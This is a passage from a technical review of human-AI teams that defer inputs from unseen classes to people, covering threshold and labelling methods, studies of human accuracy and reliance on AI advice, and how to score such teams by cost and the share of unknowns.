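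Counting each sampled error five times solves this. The 8 images then stand for 40, and the estimate is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The estimate is unbiased because each accepted unknown has a one-in-five chance of adding five to the count and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds one on average. In any particular sample, though, the human might find 5 errors or 11 instead of 8.

To allow for such luck, the system adds a safety margin to the estimate and picks the lowest threshold at which the total is no more than 5%. With the constants used in the experiments, the margin in this example is about 3.2 percentage points. The total at 0.90 is 7.2%, so the threshold must rise until only three of the eight sampled errors score above it, which lowers the total to 4.7%. Four would be too many, because the estimate would be 2% and the total 5.2%.

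The system checks many thresholds after every label, so with an ordinary confidence interval, an unsafe threshold could look safe by luck. The margin has to hold for all thresholds and at all times at once. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that theirs does with high probability, as long as the kind of unknown input doesn't change.

That proof requires a much larger margin than the researchers used in their experiments. With that margin and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the system would need roughly 17,000 unknown inputs before it could accept anything. The researchers chose smaller constants by simulating coin tosses, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their results.

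Even with the smaller margin, the human must label many inputs at the start. In simulations, the system needed about 354 unknown inputs before it could accept anything. Reaching that number took more labeling when unknowns were rarer. The human had to label the first 1,770 inputs if 20% were unknown, and more than 14,000 if 2.5% were.

After this period, the system kept its error rate below 5% on CIFAR-10 as long as the unknowns stayed the same. When the researchers switched the unknowns from digits, house numbers and textures to photographs that look more like CIFAR-10, the error rate rose above 5% and stayed there until the system had collected enough new labels. Using only the most recent labels shortened the time above 5%, but fewer labels mean a wider margin, so the human had to review more known images afterwards. The system can also return to full human review when it detects a change,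 but only after it has missed some of the new unknowns.

### Learning a better score

A threshold can only work as well as the score it applies to, so *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also uses the human's labels to train a new score. It periodically trains a small network to separate the known training images from the unknown images found so far, then sets a threshold for the new score. It also refines the error estimate. The exact number of unknown inputs the system has accepted is not known, so *ASAT* divides by a weighted count in which, as before, each sampled error counts five times.

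In tests on CIFAR-10 where the unknowns did not change, ASAT kept the error rate below 5%. It eventually accepted over 40% more of the known images than the system that adjusted only the threshold, when both started from the same common score.

But when the unknowns changed from Places365 scenes to CIFAR-100 objects, ASAT at first let through more of them than the threshold-only system did, because it had tuned its score to the old unknowns. It then recovered quickly and again accepted more known images. Adapting to one set of unknowns can therefore make a system more likely, at first, to accept unknowns from the next set.

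Yamada and colleagues also counted how many inputs the human labelled in a simulation with 100,000 inputs, 20,000 of them unknown. When the human checked 20% of accepted inputs, ASAT accepted 87% of the known inputs and 4.2% of the unknown ones. The human labelled about 46,000 inputs, more than twice the number of unknowns. Checking only 5% of accepted inputs reduced the number of labels to about 36,000 and hardly changed the error rates. But the unknowns in this simulation never changed, and a smaller sample would probably take longer to reveal a change.

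A stricter limit requires the human to label many more inputs. The human had to label about the first 2,500 inputs with a limit of 5%, but 66,000 with a limit of 1%. At the end of the 1% test, ASAT was accepting only half of the known inputs.

ASAT's formal guarantee covers a version of the system that sets each new score's threshold using only labels collected after it trained that score. In the experiments, the system used the same labels to train each score and set its threshold, which can make a score look better than it is. The observed error rates were still good, but the proof doesn't guarantee them.

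### Choosing which images to label

ASAT deals only with new classes, but images from known classes can also change in appearance. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) addresses both problems. It starts with a pool of unlabelled images that mixes ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise (a covariate shift) and images from unknown classes (a semantic shift). A person can label only a fixed number of these images, naming the class if it is one of the ten known classes and otherwise marking the image as unknown. The system uses these labels to train a classifier that copes with noise and a detector that rejects unknown classes.

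AHA selects images for labelling near the point where known and unknown images are about equally common, because the detector is least able to tell them apart there. Labelling the most unfamiliar-looking images is less useful, since most of them are unknowns that the detector would reject anyway.

To find this point, AHA ranks the images from most to least familiar. Suppose the person has labelled ten of them and the labels, in ranked order, are known, known, unknown, known, known, unknown, unknown, known, unknown and unknown. Adding one for each known image and subtracting one for each unknown gives the running totals 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The total is highest after the fifth image, so that is the best estimate of the crossover.

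AHA uses half its labels for this search. It picks a random image from the range where the crossover might lie, gets its label, narrows the range if the evidence allows, and repeats. It then uses the other half to label the images closest to the crossover, with equal numbers from each side.

The table compares AHA with labelling the most unfamiliar images first. The unknowns were photographs of textures. Each detector was set to accept 95% of ordinary known images.

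| Labels | Noisy known images labelled correctly, most unfamiliar first (%) | AHA (%) | Unknown images accepted, most unfamiliar first (%) | AHA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.8 | 85.1 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| 500 | 85.4 | 88.8 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 88.3 | 89.5 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

AHA's advantage was largest with few labels and had nearly disappeared by 2,000 labels. When the researchers made unknowns rarer in the pool, the system accepted 9.5% of the texture images with 1,000 randomly chosen labels, compared with 5.6% for AHA and 37% for SCONE, an earlier method that uses the same kind of pool without human labels. Most of the improvement over SCONE therefore came from having labels, and a smaller part from choosing them well.

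In the paper's main comparison, the share of unknowns accepted was on average 15.8 percentage points lower with AHA than with SCONE. Bai and colleagues describe this as the benefit of a few hundred labels, but the experiments behind it used 1,000. The paper also gives two figures for SCONE on house numbers, 10.86% and 0.08%. Using the second would lower the average reduction to 13.6 points, but that figure is identical to AHA's score and may be a copying error.

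In each experiment, the unknown test images came from the same dataset as the unknown images in the pool. The experiments therefore measure adaptation, as did the test of the artificial experts. They don't show whether labels for textures, for example, would help AHA reject an unfamiliar animal.

### Human labels and human mistakes

These systems ask people for different things, and only some of them learn to name the new classes.

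| System | What the human supplies | Amount of human input | Human mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakubik and colleagues | Class names and the right artificial expert | Not reported for the 30 learning steps | None |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | "Known" or "unknown" | All inputs at first, then all rejected inputs and a fifth of accepted ones | None |
| Yamada and colleagues | "Known" or "unknown" | 36,000 to 60,000 labels per 100,000 simulated inputs | None |
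| Bai and colleagues | Name of a known class, or "unknown" | 100 to 2,000 labels | None |
| Han and colleagues | Captions | About 5,000 captions per round | Any present in the captions |

The artificial experts and the classifier trained by Han and colleagues learn to label new classes, so they can eventually take over some of the human's work. The threshold systems and AHA learn only to recognise that something is unknown, so a person still has to identify every new truck, however many the system has already rejected.

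Apart from the captions, every label in these experiments is assumed to be correct. Yamada and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when specialists do the labelling, and suggest correcting for wrong labels in future work. But a small number of mistakes could disrupt the threshold method. Suppose that in the earlier example the system had also accepted 3,500 known images, and the human checked 700 of them. If the human wrongly labelled 1% of those 700 as unknown, the seven mistakes would each count five times and raise the estimated error rate from 4% to about 7%. The threshold would rise and the human would get more work. If the mislabelled images had very high scores, there might be no acceptable threshold, and the system would go back to sending everything to the human.

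The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the human took four of the eight sampled unknowns for known images, the estimate would fall to about 2%, and the system would accept more unknowns than it should. This could easily happen, because the AI accepts the unknowns that look most like known classes to it, and some of them may fool people too.

With artificial experts, a human's consistent mistake could become permanent. If the human always called a new kind of truck a car, the artificial expert would learn to do the same. It would pass the 95% accuracy test, because that test compares its answers with the human's labels. The system would then send fewer of these trucks to the human, leaving fewer chances to correct the mistake.

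## What happens when real people take part?

Many researchers have tested people working with AI advice, but very few, even in 2025 and 2026, have given them cases from classes missing from the AI's training data. The closest evidence on human accuracy comes from a contest in diagnosing skin lesions. The evidence on teams comes mostly from trials where the cases were unfamiliar for other reasons.

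### Dermatologists and untrained diagnoses

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration ran a contest for programs that diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that the 25,331 training images covered eight diagnoses, including melanoma and ordinary moles. Of the 8,238 test images, 2,047 belonged to a ninth category, "unknown", which had no training images.

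In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (2022), Combalia, Rotemberg and colleagues compared the contest's programs with expert dermatologists. They point out that earlier studies had found AI more accurate than dermatologists but had not adequately tested diseases missing from the training data. On images of such diseases, the experts were right 26% of the time and the programs 6%.

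The experts clearly did better, but their 26% accuracy is far below the accuracy assumed in simulations. If a team deferred all 2,047 unknown images to people who were right on 26% of them, it would get about 530 correct answers, whereas a simulated expert who "knows" the category would get all 2,047 right. If the dermatologists had the same nine options as the programs, they gave a familiar but wrong diagnosis to most of these images. The A²C simulation does not allow this kind of mistake for group C.

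The 25 best programs labelled 47% of the images from classes they hadn't been trained on as malignant, which could lead to many unnecessary biopsies. The comparison tested experts and programs separately, so it doesn't show how often a dermatologist would accept such a label.

*Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a system with only eight possible labels. Its developers removed the 2,047 images in the unknown category from this test set before testing the system.

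### How well do people recognise unfamiliar images?

Researchers often assume, without measuring it, that people are good at open-set recognition of everyday objects. *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition* (Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues, 2022) states that people outperform every open-set algorithm, but the experiment measured how quickly people recognise known classes.

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question showed two rows of five pictures. The first row showed one kind of object, and the worker had to find the first picture in the second row of the same kind of object. All the pictures came from 40 classes that the AI would also learn, so one known class stood in for a novel one. They kept the 42 unknown classes out of the survey so that no information about them would reach the AI during training.

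In some questions the second row contained no match, so the right answer was "none". This is close to what open-set recognition requires, but the researchers used these questions only as a quality check. The main paper gives no human accuracy for them or for the unknown classes.

Huang and colleagues collected 211,074 reaction times and found that typical times differed little between pairings of classes but varied a lot between individual images. Simulated experts defined by class have the opposite pattern, because their accuracy depends entirely on the class. Reaction times are indirect evidence about simulated experts, since a slow answer can still be correct.

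What people see next to an image can change how they classify it. In an experiment in *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), a control group classified about 98% of images correctly. A second group did equally well at first, but when its members also saw how an AI classifier had grouped each image with others, their accuracy fell to between 92% and 93%. On one image, their accuracy was 56%, compared with 99% in the control group.

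This could cause trouble when an AI defers an image from an unseen class. In A²C, for example, the human receives the classifier's probabilities along with the rejected case. For an unseen class, those probabilities are all for wrong labels, and they might mislead someone who would have recognised the image without them.

### Unfamiliar defendants and biographies

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) used three tasks and thousands of participants to test human-AI teams on unfamiliar cases. In two of the tasks, participants read a few facts about a real US defendant. One task asked them to predict whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and the other whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession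 from a list of five.

The researchers made some cases unfamiliar to the AI by splitting each dataset on a single attribute. They trained the AI for pretrial release on defendants aged 25 or over and the AI for reoffending on those aged 26 or over, so younger defendants were unfamiliar. They trained the AI for professions on biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar.

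They chose these splits to make the AI's accuracy differ as much as possible between familiar and unfamiliar cases. They rejected a split by gender, for example, because the difference in accuracy was too small. For each task, they then made five random draws of 180 familiar and 180 unfamiliar cases and kept the draw with the largest difference. This was reasonable because they wanted to see how people behave when the AI gets worse, but an ordinary change in the data would probably reduce the AI's accuracy less.

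The researchers didn't hold out any class. Young defendants had the same two possible outcomes as older ones, and the short biographies belonged to the same five professions. The change was therefore closer to a covariate shift, and the AI could still give the correct answer. The original collection of biographies covers 29 professions, so the researchers could have held one out.

For each task, they recruited 1,296 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into six groups of 216. Each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no AI help. Two groups saw the AI's predictions and explanations during a short training phase but not during the test, and the other three also saw them with each test case. The table compares the group without AI help to the AI alone.

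| Task | Cases | People alone (%) | AI alone (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | Familiar | 60.9 | 68.4 | −7.5 |
| Pretrial release | Unfamiliar | 55.9 | 55.0 | +0.9 |
| Reoffending | Familiar | 60.0 | 65.5 | −5.5 |
| Reoffending | Unfamiliar | 54.5 | 56.1 | −1.6 |
| Profession | Familiar | 63.5 | 84.1 | −20.6 |
| Profession | Unfamiliar | 68.4 | 76.6 | −8.2 |

On familiar cases, all six groups were significantly less accurate than the AI in every task. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was smaller for nearly every group, but no group significantly beat the AI. In the profession task, all six were still significantly less accurate. In the two defendant tasks, five of the twelve groups (six per task) scored slightly higher than the AI, and three of those five hadn't seen its predictions during the test.

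In the defendant tasks, the deficit shrank because the AI's accuracy fell more than people's did. On young defendants, the accuracy of people working alone fell by about 5 points in each task, while the AI's fell by 13 points for pretrial release and 9 for reoffending. The AI was then right only 55% to 56% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. In the profession task, people without AI help did better on the short biographies than on the long ones.

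Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to accuracy in the defendant tasks. It improved accuracy in the profession task, though the teams still did worse than the AI alone. Letting people edit a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed didn't improve accuracy, but it made them more likely to call the AI's help useful.

The experiment shows that making the AI worse isn't enough to make a team better than both its members. Judges might have done better than these participants, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The results also don't rule out success on held-out classes, where anyone who recognises the class can beat the AI.

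### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers can record a person's answer before and after the AI's advice to find out whether the person used it well, which a team's accuracy doesn't show. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for cases where only the person or only the AI is right at first.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Person's final decision | Outcome |
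|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Incorrect self-reliance, or under-reliance |

If the person and the AI agree from the start, the final answer reveals nothing about reliance.

This scheme doesn't work as well for unseen classes. A classifier without an "unknown" label can't give correct advice about them, so only the first two outcomes are possible. In such a test, people who ignore the AI completely look ideal. A person who switches from one wrong label to the AI's different wrong label doesn't fit any of the four outcomes. A test can measure under-reliance on unseen classes only if the AI can give a correct warning, for example that an image matches no known class.

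Studies don't always measure both kinds of mistake. The table of measures in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists 13 studies that measured over-reliance and 8 that measured under-reliance.

Liu and colleagues used a looser measure, counting "overtrust" whenever a person's answer matched a wrong AI prediction, even if the person would have given the same answer without it. In the pretrial-release task, people matched the AI's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at detecting the AI's mistakes in unfamiliar cases.

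However, the same difference appeared in the group that never saw the AI's predictions and so couldn't have been detecting its mistakes. The result shows that people and the AI shared fewer mistakes on young defendants. This could help a team, but only if people can tell which of the AI's predictions to reject.

### Looking for intrusions with GPT-4

*Bridging Expertise Gaps*, a 2025 trial with 24 participants, compared people's answers before and after advice. Tariq and colleagues recruited people who studied or researched cybersecurity but were not professional analysts and had no hands-on experience of intrusion detection. Each participant judged four samples of network traffic, two normal and two from intrusions. They judged half of the samples alone and half with GPT-4, which played the same assistant role as in A²C's simulated conversations.

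| Who decided | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| People with GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The team had a higher F1 than either people or GPT-4 alone, which is complementary performance. But people and GPT-4 were both weak on their own. For comparison, calling every sample an intrusion gives an F1 of 0.67 if half the samples are intrusions.

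The scores also come from very few cases. The published decimals match people catching 24 of 41 intrusions alone, with nine false alarms, and 18 of 24 with GPT-4, with five false alarms. The figures for people alone require at least 50 judgements, but 24 people with two samples each would make only 48, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain. The two phases may have had different proportions of intrusions, which would make their precision and F1 hard to compare. With so few intrusions, the difference in recall could also be due to chance.

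The order of the tasks is another problem. Everyone worked alone first and with GPT-4 second, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Tariq and colleagues kept this order because the task was demanding and they wanted to avoid tiring people or complicating the results. They varied the order in a companion study, in which 34 people looked for phishing emails alone and with a smaller model, Llama 2. Participants improved over the session whichever way they started, so practice probably mattered in the intrusion task too.

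The changes of mind are better evidence that GPT-4 helped, because they show a person's answers to the same sample before and after advice. In 14 cases, people corrected a wrong answer to match GPT-4. In five, they switched from a right answer to GPT-4's wrong one (over-reliance), and in six they kept a wrong answer although GPT-4 was right (under-reliance). The net gain was nine correct answers. Some people might have corrected themselves anyway after a longer look.

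These numbers suggest people weren't good at telling right advice from wrong. They took GPT-4's advice in 14 of the 20 cases where they were wrong and it was right. Tariq and colleagues classed 13% of GPT-4's responses as incorrect, which is about six if the figure refers to the 48 sessions they analysed. In that case, nearly all the incorrect responses misled somebody who had been right.

The trial can't show how such a team handles a new kind of attack. The paper doesn't name the intrusion dataset or the attacks in the samples. GPT-4 was told that a sample could be a new type of intrusion, missing from the labelled records it could consult, but the paper doesn't say whether any were new. As in the A²C experiment, GPT-4 may also have learned about the attacks in pretraining.

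GPT-4 also had instructions to treat every sample as an intrusion unless there was enough evidence that it was normal. Tariq and colleagues think this probably contributed to the higher recall. It could also help detect new attacks, but would probably cause more false alarms on a real network.

### Confidence and trust

In the phishing study, people were more likely to follow the model's advice when it was worded confidently. Definite wording multiplied the odds of following the advice by an estimated factor of almost five. One participant with no expertise in phishing reported that the AI "convinced me to change my mind (easily)".

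This is worrying for unseen classes, because classifiers can be very confident about them. A simulated expert ignores the AI's confidence, but a real person may give up a correct answer because the AI gives a wrong one with high confidence. People may also expect the AI to notice anything they find obviously new. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) describes a tendency to assume that classifiers work the way people do.

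People's own confidence also matters. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proposes a simple model of how people use advice. A person who is confident enough always keeps their own answer. A less confident person follows the AI with a probability that depends on trust and equals the share of their confident cases in which the AI agrees with them.

In this model, somebody who confidently mistakes a new kind of truck for a car will stay wrong, even if the AI correctly flags the truck as unknown. Recognising an unseen class can also make a person follow the AI less often on known classes, where it is usually right. Suppose a person is confident about 60 images from known classes, and the AI's labels match theirs on 57. Their probability of following the AI when unsure is 57/60, or 95%. If we add 20 images from an unseen class that the person recognises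 easily and the AI always mislabels, the labels match on 57 of 80 images and the probability falls to 71%.

Real people might avoid this by learning to distrust the AI only on the new class. Amin and colleagues used the model to calculate the teams' decisions from recorded human accuracy and confidence, so they didn't observe how people's trust changes.

### Security analysts at work

Trials with professional security analysts are much rarer than tests on public datasets. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 87 core studies of AI systems that filter, rank or help investigate security alerts, and only a small number had evidence from working security centres. The survey grades studies by where their evidence came from, not by whether the attacks were new to the AI, so even its best-graded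 studies may not have tested unseen attacks.

Working conditions in these centres differ from those in the trials. In one large centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. An analyst who checked 100 randomly chosen alerts a day would see one about every 100 days. In the GPT-4 trial, half of the samples were intrusions, and participants knew they were looking for intrusions.

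According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face a constant stream of false alarms cope by writing rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, skimming by severity, or relying too much on the severity scores that their tools assign. These habits are especially risky with a new kind of attack, because the tools may give it a low score. A simulated expert handles every case the same way, no matter how many false alarms came before it.

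Fatigue may also make analysts less accurate during a shift. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring this decline as accuracy at the start of the shift minus accuracy at a later time. The study they cite for the decline relied on analysts' own impressions. The intrusion study took an hour, and participants in the experiments by Liu and colleagues typically finished in under ten minutes, so both were too short to measure it.

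Researchers often use simulations or non-experts because security analysts are hard to recruit. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, trained an assistant on the decisions of simulated analysts and tested it with 13 people who weren't analysts. The assistant suggests which information to look at and shows evidence for and against each type of intrusion, without recommending an answer. In its better mode, it improved participants' accuracy by 21% and reduced their time by 24%. Withholding a recommendation may reduce over-reliance, but evidence about a fixed list of intrusions would help less with an attack that isn't on the list. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, also relied on simulation, using a simulated network for their case study.

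A field study of new attacks would be hard to run even with willing analysts. Researchers can't schedule a genuinely new attack, and if everyone misses it, there may be no record of the mistake. They could instead remove one type of attack from an AI's training data, launch an attack of that type on a test network during an ordinary shift, and record what the analysts thought before and after seeing the AI's output.

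## How should the team be scored, and how much depends on the share of unknowns?

Suppose a team handles 10,000 cases, and its rejector defers 90% of the unknown cases and 5% of the known ones to a person. If 1% of the cases are unknown, the rejector defers 90 unknown and 495 known cases, so the person reviews 585, of which about 15% are unknown. If half the cases are unknown, the rejector defers 4,500 unknown and 250 known cases, so the person reviews 4,750, of which about 95% are unknown. The rejector's AUROC is the same in both situations, because it measures how often a random unknown case is ranked above a random known one, which doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

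Overall accuracy changes with the share of unknowns, but when unknowns are rare, it barely reflects whether the team catches them. Suppose the AI labels 96% of known cases correctly, the team catches nine in ten unknown cases, and the person gets 80% of all deferred cases right. With 1% unknown, the team's accuracy is 95.0%. The AI alone, with no rejector, would catch none of the unknown cases but also score 95.0%, and would get seven more cases right. With half unknown, the team scores 83.6% and the AI alone 48%.

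In most benchmarks, the share of unknowns depends on how many classes the experimenter held back. The share was half in A²C's CIFAR-10 test and apparently about 98% in the test of artificial experts. In the large security centre described earlier, only about 0.01% of alerts were linked to real attacks, and new kinds of attack must be even rarer.

The 15% and 95% in the opening example are values of the detector's precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which π is the share of positives:

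precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The paper applies it to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alerts are correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble whose false positive rate is 9.4 times higher. This result reverses the practical conclusion from the paper's main comparison.

*What Information Matters?* (2026) prefers the area under the precision-recall curve to AUROC when unknowns are rare. But this area depends on the share of unknowns, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, so a score from a test where half the cases are unknown is a poor guide to performance in a workplace where only 1% are.

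### Separate measures

It is more informative to report the parts of the result separately. For the example, they are:

| Measure | 1% unknown | 50% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on accepted known cases | 96% | 96% |
| Unknown cases accepted | 10 of 100 (10%) | 500 of 5,000 (10%) |
| Known cases deferred | 495 of 9,900 (5%) | 250 of 5,000 (5%) |
| Human accuracy on deferred cases | 80% | 80% |
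| Cases the human reviews | 585 | 4,750 |

These figures can be used to calculate overall accuracy for any other share of unknowns, provided the rates stay the same. Human accuracy should also be split into known and unknown cases, because the overall figure can change even when the person's skill doesn't. For example, someone who was right on 95% of deferred known cases and 65% of deferred unknown ones would have an overall accuracy of 90% in the first column and 67% in the second.

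The AI's accuracy on accepted cases should be reported separately because a good detector of unknowns can be bad at spotting the AI's ordinary mistakes. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, built an artificial example in which they knew the exact distributions. They required each method to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. With the ideal detector of unknowns, the AUROC was 0.88 and the classifier was wrong on 15.7% of accepted known inputs. A method that also accounted for the risk of ordinary mistakes had the same AUROC but an error rate of 13.3%. The ideal detector of ordinary mistakes couldn't meet the requirements.

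On real images, combining the two scores helped much less. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the unknown set, the error rate on accepted known images was 0.652% for the best combination and 0.665% for the best single method, a difference of about one error per 7,700 accepted known images.

Conversely, a detector with a poor AUROC can still be useful. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs for models that predict the properties of materials. The detectors' AUROCs averaged close to chance, but abstaining on the inputs they flagged typically reduced prediction error more than abstaining at random.

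### Expected cost and the best threshold

To choose between thresholds, somebody has to decide how bad each outcome is. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) writes the cost of a detector with two terms, one for flagging familiar inputs and one for missing unfamiliar ones. A team needs more terms, because the AI makes mistakes on accepted known cases and the person makes mistakes on deferred ones. If a wrong answer on a known case costs 1, the expected cost per case is

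(1 − π) × [(1 − k) × e + k × (c + h)] + π × [(1 − u) × m + u × (c + g)].

Here π is the share of unknown cases, and k and u are the shares of known and unknown cases that the rejector defers. The AI's error rate on accepted known cases is e, and the human's on deferred known cases is h. A review costs c, accepting an unknown case costs m, and g is the average cost of the human's mistakes on deferred unknown cases.

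In the example, e is 0.04 and h is 0.2. Suppose a review costs 0.1 and a wrong answer on an unknown case also costs 1, so m is 1 and g is 0.2. Deferring a known case then raises the cost by 0.26 on average, and deferring an unknown one lowers it by 0.70. The table shows the total cost for 10,000 cases at four settings of an imaginary rejector.

| Known / unknown cases deferred | 1% unknown | 10% unknown | 50% unknown |
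|---|---|---|---|
| None | 496 | 1,360 | 5,200 |
| 1% / 60% | **480** | 963 | 3,113 |
| 5% / 90% | 562 | **847** | 2,115 |
| 20% / 98% | 942 | 1,142 | **2,030** |

The best setting, in bold, defers more cases as unknowns become more common. If the penalty for a review were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the best setting would move up one row in every column, and the team should defer nothing when 1% of cases are unknown. Larger penalties for mistakes favor deferring more. If the penalty for a wrong answer on an unknown case were 10, as it might be for an attack, the 5% / 90% setting would be best even with 1% unknown.

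These figures assume that the AI is equally accurate on the known cases it keeps and those it defers. In practice, detectors tend to defer known cases that the AI would have got wrong, as Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) note in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. Counting all those deferrals as mistakes makes a detector look worse than it is.

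Franc and colleagues derive the best rule for a single input x. The system should reject it when

r(x) + L × π/(1 − π) × g(x) > C.

In this formula, r(x) is the expected loss from the classifier's label if the input is known, and g(x) is how much more likely such an input is among unknowns than among knowns. L is the extra loss from accepting an unknown instead of rejecting it, and C is the loss from rejecting a known. The factor π/(1 − π) is about 0.01 when 1% of inputs are unknown and 1 when half are, so the same value of g(x) counts 99 times as much in the second case.

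Jakubik and colleagues scored their artificial experts by accuracy minus half the share of cases the human reviews. This is one choice of weights, with a penalty of 1 for every wrong answer, whether the case is known or unknown, and 0.5 for every review. Deferring to the human then raises the score only if the human's chance of being right is more than 50 percentage points higher than the AI's. On images of untrained skin diseases, the dermatologists' lead over the programs was only 20 points, so by this measure none of those images should go to a dermatologist. These weights seem wrong for melanoma, but they may be reasonable for sorting holiday photographs.

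### When nobody knows the share of unknowns

*PACO* (2026) observes that most methods tune the threshold on validation data, estimate it from assumptions about the unknowns or adjust it during use.

For a fixed threshold, the expected cost is linear in π, the share of unknowns, so only the average of the plausible shares matters. Someone who thinks 1% and 50% are equally likely should choose the best setting for 25.5%, which in the table is 5% / 90%. This choice is also safe because its cost is at most 85 above the best in every column, while the other settings can be much further off.

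Franc and colleagues avoid using π. The user sets a minimum share of known cases to accept and a maximum share of unknown ones, and the system minimises its errors on accepted known cases within those limits. Somebody still has to judge how serious each kind of error is when picking the two limits. A 10% limit on accepted unknowns also allows 10 mistakes in one of the situations above and 500 in the other.

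It may be possible to estimate the share of unknowns from the stream of unlabelled cases that arrive during use. Narasimhan and colleagues train a neural network to compare this stream with the training data, which contains only known classes. For inputs that could only belong to a known class, the ratio of their density in the stream to their density in the training data should equal the share of known cases. If they are 90% as common in the stream, about 10% of the stream is unknown. This assumes that known cases still look as they did in training. A new camera or computer network could change how they look, which could make the inputs used for the estimate rarer and raise the estimated share of unknowns even if no new class has appeared.

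In the CIFAR-100 tests, the method usually did best when the stream and the test contained the same kind of unknowns. When the kinds differed, versions trained only on known images often did better.

Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, rank a system's decisions by risk so that people can check the riskiest first. If the system accepted an input, they estimate the chance that it is unknown and the chance that it belongs to a known class other than the one the system chose. If the system rejected it, they estimate the chance that it was known and add a penalty for poor-quality inputs. The final score is a weighted sum.

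The quality of the ranking depends heavily on its weights. On a face-recognition benchmark, it scored 0.44 with equal weights and 0.83 with tuned ones, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. But tuning can make one kind of error harder to find. In a test on questions from Yahoo Answers, nearly all the mistakes were known topics that the system had wrongly rejected, so the tuning favoured finding those. The AUROC for finding wrongly accepted unknowns fell from 0.77 to 0.20, far worse than chance, so a reviewer who followed this ranking would reach most of those unknowns last.

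Erlygin and colleagues set the prior probability of an unknown to 0.5 in every experiment. They say earlier work found the underlying model robust to this choice, but their own results don't show how much a wrong guess would hurt performance.

### Limits on human review

Scoring with a cost per review assumes that the team can always get another review, but often it can't. If the person in the opening example had time for only 585 reviews and the share of unknowns rose from 1% to 50%, they could review at most 585 of the 5,000 unknown cases. If the AI had to answer the rest, the team's accuracy would be at most 53%, instead of 83.6%.

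*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models a security centre where analysts can review only some of the alerts. Three detectors raise the alerts, and the system acts automatically on any that nobody reviews. Analysts confirm 90% of the real attacks they review and 5% of the false alarms. When the share of alerts reviewed rises from 12% to 100%, the share of harmless events that lead to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks stopped also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts sometimes dismiss real attacks.

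Reviewing every event isn't necessarily best, at least if automatic action always works. Aljumaily and colleagues also claim that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all, but this doesn't follow from their model. The rates of missed attacks and false alarms both change linearly with the share of events reviewed, so if each error and each review carries a fixed penalty, the best choice is to review either nothing or as much as possible. In the simulation, where 2% of events are attacks, full review leads to about 20 more missed attacks and 1,300 fewer false alarms per 10,000 events than no review. Leaving aside the analysts' time, full review is therefore better unless a missed attack is more than about 67 times as bad as a false alarm.

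The parameters are illustrative, and analysts in the model pick alerts at random. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing alerts by score would generally work better. The analysts also see only what the detectors flag, so they can't catch a new attack that all three detectors miss.

Total workload can also hide an uneven split among experts. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, report the total number of queries, the most that any one expert received and the average per expert consulted. Their method picks the expert who is best at telling the remaining plausible labels apart. On CIFAR-10 images labelled by real people, each expert consulted received up to 11 times fewer queries than when the most accurate expert was always asked. All the classes in that test were known, and the method would have no record of which experts recognise a new class.

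### Switching policy when the data change

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that a team should switch policies when a learned rule's estimates become unreliable, rather than rely on one deferral rule.

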